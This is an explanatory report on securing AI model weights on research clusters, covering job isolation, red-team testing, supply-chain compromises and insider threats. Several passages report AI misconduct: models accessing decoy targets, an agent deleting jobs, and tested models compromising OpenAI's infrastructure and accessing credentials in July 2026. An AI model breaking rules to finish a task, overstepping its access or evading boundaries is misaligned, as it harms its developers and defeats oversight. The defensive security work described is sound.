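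The scheduler can attach an identity to each job as it starts, so a developer can use per-job identities for storage and tiers for the fabric. This fits the advice in NIST's 2024 guide to classify machines by type and apply suitable controls to each, partly to limit the effect on performance.

Supercomputer operators also seem wary of mixing sensitivity levels. Slides from ShorePoint, a company that works on supercomputer security, report growing interest in sharing systems as costs rise, but a preference for tenants at the same sensitivity level. They give no data to support this. The slides also describe a setup in which people log in to a less sensitive area while the sensitive work runs on machines without interactive access. This setup would suit a weight tier, since a large training run rarely needs people to type commands on its machines.

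Separate clusters make most sense for work that is both very sensitive and steady. If the work uses only 60 percent of its cluster, the rest sits idle, and lending those machines to other projects brings back the sharing that the separate cluster was meant to prevent. Tiers on one cluster waste less because the operator can clean a machine and move it to another tier. Unlike tiers, a separate cluster can protect against a compromised management plane, but only if it has its own management plane.

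### Stating the claim and testing from an ordinary job

An acceptance test starts with a written claim that somebody could prove wrong. "Our jobs are isolated" is too vague to test. A testable claim is "Code running in any general experiment, with that experiment's identity and without administrator rights on its host, cannot read the weights of an unreleased model from storage, memory or network traffic." A stronger claim would also cover an attacker who controls the host. The developer should name the clusters covered and list every exception, because each exception is a possible route to the weights that the claim doesn't cover.

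The security team then submits an ordinary experiment from a normal researcher's account with the standard settings. From inside the job, the team records which folders and storage locations it can read, which services respond, and which machines it can reach over the fabric and the ordinary network. It then compares the results with the inventory. If the job can read a weight file, the claim is false. If it can reach an unexpected service, the team has to find out what that service can reach before deciding whether the claim holds.

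A blocked connection is weaker evidence because it shows only that one identity could not use one path at one time. It may also mean that the test was broken. To rule this out, the team should run the same check from a job that is supposed to have access and confirm that it succeeds. The team can test the fabric by attempting a connection between two test machines in different partitions, then confirming that the adapter discards the packets and that the monitoring system receives a report. If the adapter discards the packets but no report arrives, the boundary works but the alarm needs fixing.

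The team should repeat the test with administrator rights on a host set aside for the purpose. If a connection opens only with those rights, the boundary that had blocked it depended on the operating system. This directly tests the last column of the table of layers, and the result may differ from the network diagram.

A small test cluster can't replace these checks. The 2025 NIST draft notes that a test environment with the production system's scale and specialized hardware is often impractical. The production cluster's partition tables and storage permissions also contain years of changes that a new test cluster would lack. The team therefore has to run at least the reachability checks on the production cluster, slowly enough not to disturb the training run.

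### Decoy files and configuration drift

Decoy files provide some evidence that the boundary still holds in the months after a one-time test. The security team creates files that look like checkpoints but contain no real weights, puts them where no job has a reason to read, and sets an alarm on each. If a job reads a decoy, either its permissions are too broad or somebody is exploring the cluster. Backup programs and malware scanners will also read the decoys, so the team has to recognize those reads without ignoring everything else done from the same accounts.

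A lack of alerts from the decoys proves little, because it could mean that nobody has looked, that an intruder went straight to the real files, or that the alarm has stopped working. The team can rule out a broken alarm by periodically reading a decoy on purpose and timing the response. Decoys cannot detect reads of accelerator memory over the fabric, because those reads don't go through the storage service.

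The alarms depend on logs, and general guidance may set the wrong logging priorities for protecting weights. The 2025 draft gives detailed logging the highest priority in the management zone, followed by the access zone, with storage and computing lower. That makes sense for a research supercomputer with enormous volumes of routine data. A developer protecting a few very valuable files should log every read of the weight store in detail, even if it keeps only summaries for other datasets.

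Configuration drift is the gradual divergence of the settings in force from those the developer approved. According to NIST's 2024 guide, machines in a supercomputer are checked against a central record on a regular schedule. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it enforced the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. These practices catch many errors, but jobs start and stop between checks. If checks run every six hours, an opening that appears at a random moment lasts three hours on average before a check finds it, while copying the weights within the cluster can take less than a minute.

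Checks should therefore also run when each job starts and ends. Before a job starts, the scheduler can confirm that the job's machines belong only to the expected partitions and mount only the approved folders. After the job ends, the scheduler can confirm that the partition entries are gone, the job's storage token no longer works and the accelerators' memory is clear. A machine that fails a check should stay out of service until someone finds the cause.

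Some signs of failure appear over weeks. The number of machines that belong to two tiers may grow, temporary exceptions may stay in place past their end dates, or the file of expected fabric devices may no longer match the hardware. A sudden drop to zero in rejected packets also deserves attention, because it more likely means that a check has been disabled than that programs have stopped sending forbidden packets.

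### Red teams with different starting points

A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The access the team starts with determines what its test can show. A team that spends its whole contract trying to get past the company's login page may never test the boundaries between jobs.

| Starting access | Goal | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside one ordinary experiment | Reach weights or another job | The basic boundary fails against an outsider who has got code into a job |
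| A researcher's account | Read weights or start a more privileged job | Storage permissions or scheduler rules are too broad |
| Administrator rights on one host | Reach other hosts or other jobs' files | A boundary depends on the host's operating system |
| A job inside the weight tier | Reach a different model's weights | The tier is too broad, or storage identities are too weak |

Tests that start with administrator rights on one host are especially important because, according to NIST's 2024 guide, administrator rights on one compute node can, in some configurations, amount to the same rights on every system in the cluster. Tests that start with administrator credentials for the whole cluster examine a different claim, since job isolation is not designed to stop someone who can change its settings.

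Giving the team a head start also compensates for its limited time. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, while an OC3 team of ten working for three months puts in about 130. Because the testers have less than 5 percent of the attackers' time, their failure to get in from outside is weak evidence of whether an OC3 operation would succeed. If they start inside a job, they can spend all of their time testing the isolation boundary.

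The team can take specific targets from RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4. At SL3, it can try to make a full copy of the weights without the approvals that RAND requires. At SL4, it can try to run an unapproved program on a machine that holds weights, and to send data out faster than the hardware limit allows. RAND asks for layers of defence at both levels. To check that they are independent, the developer can give the team a way past one layer and see whether the others still hold. If administrator rights on one host let an attacker bypass both a container and a network rule, the two should count as a single layer against that attacker.

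The 2025 draft notes that assessors who know high-performance computing produce more effective results, and a team used to office networks might never examine the fabric. ShorePoint's slides report that assessments at US Department of Energy sites use both red teams and "purple" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together, and that lessons are shared between sites.

Developers publish much less about their own tests. In 2024, OpenAI reported that internal and external red teams had tested its research environment and that an outside consultancy had done a penetration test, but it did not publish where the testers started or what they reached. Such a statement is some evidence of effort, but to judge whether the boundary between jobs held, an outside reader would also need the written claim being tested, the date of the test, the testers' starting access and the failures they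 found.

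## Containing compromised experiment code and third-party packages

Job isolation is most useful against hostile code that arrives inside an ordinary experiment. Such code starts with only one job's permissions. Its author usually wrote it to work at thousands of organizations and doesn't know where the AI developer keeps its weights, whereas a dishonest employee might. The code therefore has to explore the cluster first, and a good boundary blocks and reports that exploration.

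Experiments install third-party packages, and those packages install others that the researcher never chose. Each package normally runs with the same permissions as the researcher's own program.

Isolation does much less if the package also runs in a job that holds weights. In the earlier example of a cluster with 500 jobs, 20 of which hold weights, a malicious package that reaches one job at random has a 96 percent chance of landing in a job without weights, and it then has to cross a boundary to reach them. If the package is a core library that all 500 jobs install, the 20 jobs with weights run it too, and boundaries between jobs don't protect the weights. The developer then has to rely on checking packages beforehand and limiting what can leave the cluster.

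### One package on two clusters

Suppose a researcher tries a new way of logging results in an experiment that needs no unreleased weights. The experiment installs a logging package whose newest version collects files and keys and sends them to an outside server.

On a flat cluster, where nothing separates the jobs, a compromised package can read whatever the researcher's account can read. That includes the weights if the machine mounts the shared file system that holds the checkpoints. The job can also connect to any internet address, so the main remaining obstacle to stealing the weights is their size. At one gigabit per second, sending 2 TB of 16-bit weights takes almost four and a half hours, and sending a four-bit copy takes a little over an hour.

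An isolated cluster applies a control to the same package at each stage. The last column of the table lists a credential that would remove that protection if someone had left it inside the job.

| Stage | Flat cluster | Isolated cluster | Credential that would undo the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the package | Job fetches the newest version from the public index | Job can install only approved versions from an internal mirror | Token that can add packages to the mirror |
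| Looking for files | Checkpoint folder is open | Sandbox contains only the experiment's own folders | Login key for a machine that mounts the checkpoints |
| Asking the storage service for weights | Researcher's account can read them | Job's token covers only the experiment's data | Researcher's personal storage key |
| Contacting other machines | Any machine on the cluster can answer | Network rules and fabric partitions keep the job out of the weight tier | Scheduler token that can start jobs in the weight tier |
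| Sending data out | Any internet address | Approved addresses only | Token for an approved outside service that accepts uploads |

If no one has approved the new version for the mirror, the attack ends at the first stage. If someone approved it by mistake, the package runs but can reach only the experiment's code and data. Their theft can do harm, since they may contain research ideas, but it doesn't give the attacker the weights.

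A forgotten credential can undo the protection that the sandbox and the job's narrow token provide. Researchers often put keys in environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts. If one of those keys gives read access to the checkpoint store, the malicious package can use it, and the storage service will accept the request as if the researcher had made it. If the package can also send the key out of the cluster, the thief can use it after the job ends, unless the store rejects requests from outside the cluster.

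Short-lived job tokens avoid much of this, as long as researchers' home folders also stay out of the sandbox. The acceptance test run from an ordinary job should also search for credentials. The security team lists every key and token the job can read and tries each one against the weight store. If any of them works, the job has wider permissions than it was assigned.

### The PyTorch and LiteLLM compromises

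PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training models. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who used pip, the usual Python installer, to install PyTorch's "nightly" version (a test version with the latest changes) on Linux also received a malicious package. According to PyTorch, somebody had uploaded it to PyPI, the public package index, under the same name as a component that PyTorch kept on its own index. The installer gave priority to the public copy.

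The package collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take at most about 100 MB from that folder, or one twenty-thousandth of a 2 TB model. It could not have stolen a frontier model's weights, but keys and passwords easily fit within that limit. In its account, PyTorch gives no number of installations and says that users of the stable version were unaffected. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims had no obvious way to check this, so the sensible response was to replace every exposed key.

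Boundaries between jobs would not have protected keys that were already inside the affected job. A sandbox that excluded the home folder would have left the package less to steal. Outbound controls could have stopped the theft, but only if they covered domain-name lookups, which the package used to send out the stolen data. Job isolation would have mattered later, if someone had used a stolen key to enter a cluster and look for weights. PyTorch fixed the cause by renaming the component and registering a harmless placeholder under the new name on the public index.

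A more recent case involved LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026, starting at 10:39 UTC, and stayed available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The LiteLLM team and PyPI had deleted both by 16:00, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*.

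The malicious code looked for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the tokens that programs use to control a Kubernetes cluster, and sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code spread to Kubernetes clusters.

The quick discovery was partly luck. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug in the malicious code crashed the machines that ran it. Without that bug, the code might have stayed available for much longer, so developers should not assume they will hear about the next case within an hour.

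LiteLLM's notice does not give the number of systems that installed the two versions. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cites public reports from August that roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations were exposed. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* gives 95 million downloads for the preceding month, or about 88,000 per 40 minutes on average, across all versions. The 434,000 exposed pipelines therefore probably include some that never ran the malicious versions, unless many systems fetched those versions from other copies after the quarantine.

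Isolation could have helped in two places. The first was LiteLLM's own build system. An advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code. LiteLLM also believes the attack began with Trivy, though it was still investigating when it published its notice. A scanner doesn't need to publish releases, and if the scanning job had been unable to reach the publishing token, a compromised scanner could not have exposed it. LiteLLM has since built a new release system with isolated environments and a clearer separation between building and publishing.

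An AI developer that installed a malicious version of LiteLLM could also have limited the damage. A job token without permission to start work elsewhere would have blocked the spread through the cluster, and allowing connections only to approved internet addresses would have blocked the upload. These controls would have helped less if the developer ran LiteLLM as a shared gateway, because such a gateway holds keys to many services, which the malicious code could have collected.

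Neither PyTorch nor LiteLLM reports that anyone stole a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft, but that finding predates the LiteLLM compromise. Both compromised packages collected credentials, which a thief can keep and use months later, and the victim may never connect that theft with the package. These cases therefore mainly show developers why it matters what an experiment can read and where it can send data.

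### Code written by models

Language models are a second source of untrusted code on a research cluster. Researchers ask coding agents to write and launch experiments. During reinforcement learning and many evaluations, a model writes programs that the cluster runs automatically, often without anyone reading them first. Such a program can do harm by mistake, as when an agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs. It can also do harm because breaking a rule helps the model complete its task.

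A review process that works for packages works poorly for code written by a model. Everyone who installs a given version of a package gets the same code, so one careful review covers all of them, and one victim can warn the rest. A model writes new code each time and can try a different approach when the first one fails. It may also have more information about the cluster than the author of a malicious package, for example because it has worked on the developer's internal code.

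A reinforcement learning job involves both the model's weights and untrusted code. Some machines hold the weights and generate the model's attempts, while others run the programs in those attempts. Isolating the job from other jobs doesn't separate these two groups of machines, so the developer needs another boundary inside the job. This boundary keeps the machines that run the programs outside the weight tier and allows them only to receive programs and return results. If the two groups share a fabric partition to save time, code that escapes its sandbox may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights.

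Training can make a model less likely to write harmful code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that were based on the hardest tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation and included decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56 percent of tests that simulated the evaluation's environment. Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and instructed them to develop exploits, so the results don't show how often ordinary research code would be harmful.

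Finding no attempts in a limited number of tests also doesn't rule out rare ones. If a model tried to attack its surroundings in 1 percent of runs, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 300 tests. Even at a rate of one in a million, a cluster that runs a million programs a day would average one attempt a day. Better training is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but the cluster still needs isolation to contain those that occur.

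### OpenAI's requirements after July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure through shared services, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

That account lists customer data, product functionality and availability as unaffected, but does not say whether the models reached any weights. This matters because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models accessed credentials tied to several internal systems. An outside review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research does not answer the question either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

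OpenAI tightened control of the weights of the model family that drove the incident. According to its technical report, it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and started replacing their encryption keys. The company had reported all workloads using this family shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint on 29 July. These steps are not evidence that anyone copied the weights. The six-day gap shows why a developer needs an inventory of checkpoints before an emergency, when staff have to find every copy quickly.

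On 18 August, OpenAI set out stricter rules for research workloads in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Any workload that runs model-generated or otherwise untrusted code now needs a stronger sandbox. The rule also covers software that a model's outputs could compromise. For example, a grading program may open a model-written file to score it. If a flaw in the grader lets code in that file take control of the grader, the code gains the grader's permissions, which may be broader than those of the original sandbox.

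OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or one supporting service does not, by itself, give unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is easier to test than a general promise of isolation, because a red team can start with full control of one workload and then repeat the exercise from one supporting service. To pass, the cluster needs at least one control outside the workload's host.

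The company also reported removing potentially vulnerable shared services. A shared service can undo much of the benefit of separating jobs. If the weight tier and the general experiments share a service that any job can change, an intruder in any experiment may be able to use it to reach the weight jobs. Giving each tier its own copy of the service avoids this, as long as the copies do not accept changes from each other.

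Another change was to reduce standing privileges, the permissions that an account holds all the time rather than only when it needs them. This limits the damage from a credential left inside a job. Suppose an engineer needs access to a weight store for two hours a week. A stolen key would work for all 168 hours of the week if the permission were permanent, but for only two if it were temporary, and a request outside those two hours can trigger an alarm.

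As of the August document, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, and a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments. The strictest rules applied to work involving Astra, models specialized in cybersecurity, and other cyber-related workloads. An ordinary experiment could therefore have weaker protection than the headline requirements suggest.

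According to the technical report of 26 August, high-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster limit the code's network access, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI was also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads could still reach. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that the company had put new safety and security requirements in place and then restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, while holding back some smaller experimental runs.

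These are sensible responses to the July failure, but they leave questions about the weights. The documents do not make clear whether "internal networks" includes the fabric, or which experiments can read checkpoints. In an earlier statement on Astra, OpenAI mentioned stronger weight protections and encryption but did not explain them. The published requirements also include no test results for the new boundaries.

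Monitoring is too slow to stop an internal copy of the weights, which can finish in under a minute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

### Pinned, reviewed and signed packages

Package controls reduce the chance that hostile code runs, while isolation limits what it can reach if it does. To pin a package, the developer records the exact version to install, ideally with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The installer then rejects anything else. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies, were not affected by the March compromise because the image used pinned versions. Pinning with a checksum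 would also have blocked the false PyTorch component, although people who install a nightly version usually want the newest code.

Pinned packages eventually need updating, and each update could bring in a malicious version. Reviewing updates before installing them can catch some of these, but reviewers cannot read every line of hundreds of packages, and automated scanners bring risks of their own, as Trivy did at LiteLLM. A waiting period takes less work. Waiting until a release is a day old would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, but not the malicious PyTorch component, which was available for about five days. Waiting a week would have avoided both, but it would also delay security fixes, so the developer needs a quick way to approve urgent ones.

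A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM appears to have bypassed the official release process and uploaded packages directly to PyPI. Installers would have rejected those packages if they had required a signature from a key available only to that process. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images. However, a signature does not show that code is safe, and an attacker who controls the release process can get a valid signature for malicious code.

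Package controls make a malicious package less likely to run, and isolation makes one that does run less likely to reach the weights. Suppose a malicious package has a 10 percent chance of running in some experiment each year and, on a flat cluster, a 50 percent chance of then reaching the weights. The yearly risk to the weights is 5 percent. If package controls cut the chance of running to 2 percent, that risk falls to 1 percent. If isolation instead cuts the chance of reaching the weights to 5 percent, the risk falls to 0.5 percent. With both, it falls to 0.1 percent.

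The combined figure is too optimistic if one failure can defeat both controls. An internal package mirror creates this risk because every job depends on it. An intruder who can change the mirror could put a malicious package into the jobs that hold weights, without crossing the fabric or reading the checkpoint store from an experiment. Jobs should therefore be able to read from the mirror but not write to it, and the weight tier should have its own mirror with fewer packages.

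A job that holds weights has little protection from a package inside it, but its software can change slowly, so the developer can pin exact package versions and review them carefully. Experiments change their packages every day, and strict approval would slow them down or encourage researchers to work around it. For experiments, and for any code that a model writes, the developer should expect some hostile code to get through and put more of the effort into isolation.

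## Limiting what a malicious insider can take

A malicious employee often knows where the weights are and may have permission to read them, unlike the author of a hostile package. They can also wait for months, ask colleagues how a system works, or apply for a role with wider access. How much job isolation helps therefore depends mainly on what the employee can already do.

### Experimenters, weight users and administrators

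Experimenters can submit jobs but have no permission to read the weights. Weight users read the weights for their work, such as fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings. Administrators run the scheduler, the fabric, the storage or the machines.

| Insider | What job isolation does | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Keeps the person's jobs away from other jobs' files, memory and traffic | Checks on who gets wider access |
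| Weight user | Limits the person to the models that their own jobs handle | Interfaces that don't provide a copy; a second person's approval; logs |
| Administrator | Little, because the administrator can change the boundary | Divided administration; approval of changes; encryption that the host cannot undo |

A malicious experimenter faces the same boundaries as a hostile software package but is less likely to set off an alarm, because someone who has read the internal documentation has no need to open decoy files or try machines at random. The boundaries therefore have to stop the experimenter without much help from detection.

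Isolation does little to stop an insider who is authorized to use model weights, because the storage service is supposed to give that person's jobs the files. But it can limit how much the insider takes. If a company keeps ten unreleased models in separate tiers, an authorized user on one project can take one model instead of ten.

The risk from an administrator depends on how the company divides the work. If one team configures the fabric and another controls the checkpoint store, a fabric administrator could add an experiment to the weight tier's partition but still could not read the store. In a small company, the same few engineers may hold all these roles so that any of them can repair a fault at night, which means each can also remove every layer of protection.

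Hardware could reduce what administrators see. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory and keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip. A host administrator would then see only encrypted data. They note that current products fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the host's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

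### Insider cases since 2022

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of a model. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked in the advertising technology team. The company's statement, quoted by Futurism, says the interference targeted a research project and did not affect commercial projects or ByteDance's large models. This was sabotage, and the company did not accuse the intern of taking weights.

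Both sides gave fuller accounts two years later, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The former intern, Tian Keyu, said in a podcast that he had stopped or stalled a colleague's programs about five times over roughly ten days because he objected to how that colleague treated others. Former teammates say the interference lasted about four months and affected two projects. Three of them vouch for this account by name, but it remains one side's version, and Tian had not responded to it when ifeng published the article. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million, and the company has appealed.

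The teammates say they found altered code on one machine and that its login records listed only the owner and Tian. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which draws on the same account, adds that the first affected project kept data on a server shared within the group. If that is right, isolation between projects could have prevented much of the harm by denying Tian a login to a colleague's machine and write access to another project's data. Isolation between teams would not have helped, because he and his targets were on the same team. The teammates also say he joined the meetings held to find the fault, which is a good reason for someone outside the affected project to keep and review the login records.

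In a Beijing criminal case, the failure was even simpler, because an engineer's login still worked after he lost permission to use a cluster. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), relaying Red Star News, reports that the company had moved his department's data to a new cluster and told the department's staff that they were no longer allowed to use the old one. The engineer, named Wang, confirmed that he had received this message. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster, failed to find his own department's folder, started deleting another department's and went home.

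The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 TB, including models the other department had developed and the data used to train them. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and a court dismissed his appeal in June 2026.

Job isolation would very probably have changed this outcome. A storage identity limited to Wang's own department could not have deleted another department's files, even if nobody had closed his old account. The company had relied on an instruction when it needed a technical control. Wang deleted the files rather than stealing them, but the slow response matters for theft too. A thief sending data at one gigabit per second could copy out a 2 TB model almost four times in 17 hours.

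Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was prosecuted for a theft that did not include model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was also pursuing ventures with technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

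In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge had thrown out part of the verdict. He rejected the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended, at the time, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

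Separating jobs on Google's clusters would not have stopped the former engineer convicted of stealing its trade secrets, because he took documents that he could open as an employee. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could also open much of this material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Narrower document permissions and a block on uploads to personal accounts would have been more relevant.

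Weights are easier to restrict than the material Ding took. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can convey some of it. By contrast, nobody can memorize a trillion parameters. Slow theft like Ding's is still a risk for weights, because someone taking a 2 TB model over the same period would need to move less than 6 GB a day.

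Model weights have leaked through people who received a copy legitimately. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's cluster, so both are consistent with there being no confirmed weight theft. Job isolation could not have prevented them, because the copies were already on other organizations' machines.

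### How many people should be able to read the weights?

RAND's interviewees agreed that insiders are a significant risk to the weights, but disagreed about whether a developer has to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. The group knew the companies well, but its views on how many people should have access don't represent a consensus among insider-threat specialists.

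One reason to keep the group with access small is that each additional person raises the chance of an attempted theft. Suppose that each person with access has an independent one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one of them tries is 39 percent. With 20 people, it is 2 percent. Better vetting is only a partial substitute for a smaller group. If vetting made each of the 500 people ten times less likely to try, the chance would still be about 5 percent.

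The one in 1,000 figure is invented for illustration, and real insiders don't act independently of one another. Colleagues may share a grievance, and an intelligence service may approach several of them. Each member of a small group is also a more attractive target for bribery or threats, because an outsider knows that only these people can provide the file. Cutting access therefore helps less than the arithmetic suggests, though the benefit would have to be very much smaller to reverse the conclusion.

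The stronger objection, from people who need the models for research, is that a company with hundreds of researchers cannot send all its fine-tuning and interpretability work through 20 people without long delays. Frustrated staff might then make unofficial copies, which would leave the developer worse off than before.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "access" means. Hundreds of people may need to run a model, change it or measure what happens inside it, but very few of them need a copy of the weights that they can take away. A developer should aim to limit the number of people who can read or copy the raw weights to the low tens, and give everyone else interfaces. If the interfaces are too limited for the research, researchers will again press for that group to be enlarged.

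The draft SL5 standard also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most important models and infrastructure, with closer vetting and monitoring at higher levels. Vetting ranges from baseline checks at the lowest level to interviews with the employee and their references at the highest two. People with the widest access also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to resist the most capable states, or whether governments would have to help.

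### Using the weights without copying them

A restricted interface lets a researcher use the weights through a fixed set of operations. To fine-tune a model, for example, the researcher uses an ordinary job to submit training data and settings. A service inside the weight tier checks the request, loads the model, trains it and saves the new weights inside the tier. The researcher receives a summary of the results and a name for the new model to use in later requests.

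Interpretability research needs more detailed output. The researcher chooses prompts and requests the values that certain parts of the model produce while processing them, and the service returns those values up to a size limit. This is enough for many studies, but some researchers will want to run their own analysis code on the machines that hold the weights, and any code running there could read the weights.

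The draft SL5 standard deals with this by allowing only tested and signed code inside a weight enclave. AI models conduct their experiments in confined environments outside the enclave. Signing works well for widely used tools that change slowly. For new methods, a developer could let researchers write and debug their code on a less valuable model, then review the finished version once before running it on the most valuable one. Reviewers would have fewer programs to check, and researchers would wait for review less often.

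Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to extract something the developer meant to protect. They find that current confidential-computing systems for accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They see promise in a research design that checks the order of tasks in firmware, and in a limited set of operations verified both individually and in combination. Neither is available as a standard product.

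Until better protection exists, limiting each person's total output reduces the risk. Suppose the interface returns at most 1 GB per researcher per day. Under RAND's cautious assumption that the effective size of a 2 TB model is 200 GB, one researcher would need at least 200 days to extract it, even if all the output were useful. Ten researchers working together would need at least 20 days. The service should therefore track total output over months and across people working on the same model, because a daily limit alone would not reveal a slow theft.

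Job isolation forces researchers to access the weights through the interface, where the developer can limit and record their requests. Without isolation, a researcher whose ordinary job can open the checkpoint folder, restore a backup or read an inference server's memory can bypass the interface and copy the weights directly.

The machines that run the interface need the same protection. They belong inside the weight tier and should accept only requests, never programs or login sessions from general experiments. A red team can test this by starting with an ordinary interface user's account and looking for any way to read the weights without going through the interface. A separate test should try to extract protected information through permitted requests, since a leak of that kind would require different fixes.

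### A second person's approval

Some people will still need the raw weights, for example to move a model to a new data center or repair a damaged checkpoint. Requiring a second person's approval prevents one dishonest employee from getting the weights alone. The employee who needs access files a request that specifies the model, purpose, destination and duration. If a second person approves the request, the storage service grants only that access and withdraws it when the time ends.

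The check must run in the storage service or another system that the requester cannot change. If a company requires approval through a ticketing system but the requester's account can read the weights without a ticket, a thief can skip the approval.

Approval works better with a small group. If each person has the same one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least two people would do so is 9 percent in a group of 500 and about 0.02 percent in a group of 20. Two dishonest people would also have to find each other, so the chance of collusion is lower than these figures. A thief might prefer to deceive an honest colleague with a plausible request.

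Approvers are easier to deceive when approvals are routine, because an engineer who receives 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The developer can reduce the number by moving ordinary work to interfaces, so that a request to copy raw weights stands out. The approver should understand the work but report to a different manager, since employees may find it hard to refuse their own boss.

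The draft SL5 standard requires two people to approve critical operations on the most important models. It also requires two-person integrity in its most protected areas, which means that nobody works there alone. The approvers may not see what someone later does with a machine, but a colleague in the room can. Working in pairs takes a lot of staff time, so it suits rare physical work better than daily research.

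Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as a distinct kind of insider threat. A coding agent that works under a researcher's account has that researcher's permissions. It should instead have its own identity with narrower rights, and its agreement should never count as the second person's approval. Otherwise, one employee who controls the agent could both make a request and approve it.

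The same rule should apply to changes to the boundary itself, so a fabric administrator who wants to add a machine to the weight tier should need a second administrator to apply the change. Emergencies require an exception, because an overnight fault can stop a run on thousands of accelerators. A workable exception lets one engineer act immediately, alerts several people outside the team and expires within hours.

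### Temporary rights and logs

Temporary access rights help less against an insider than against a stolen key, because an insider can make a normal request during working hours and copy the weights before the access expires. But the insider has to give a reason each time, and each request leaves a record. Temporary rights also remove access that people no longer need. Wang's old login would have failed if the company had required him to renew it.

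Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned from Google. He had already moved them to his personal account by then, so removing his access on his last day would have been too late. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by departing employees by reviewing their access to weights over the previous year and ending that access as soon as they give notice.

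Logs can identify an insider, although often only after the damage is done. To detect a slow theft, the security team has to compare each person's total reads with what their current work requires. It also needs to send the logs to a system that the cluster's administrators cannot alter, because an administrator who can delete entries can hide the fact that they copied the weights. Someone other than those administrators should read the alerts.

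Fear of punishment may deter some insiders, but developers should not rely on it. The standard sentencing range in Ding's case was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, and the judge had to go above it. The prospect of a sentence may also matter little to someone who plans to leave the country or acts under threat from a government.

### What developers commit to on insiders

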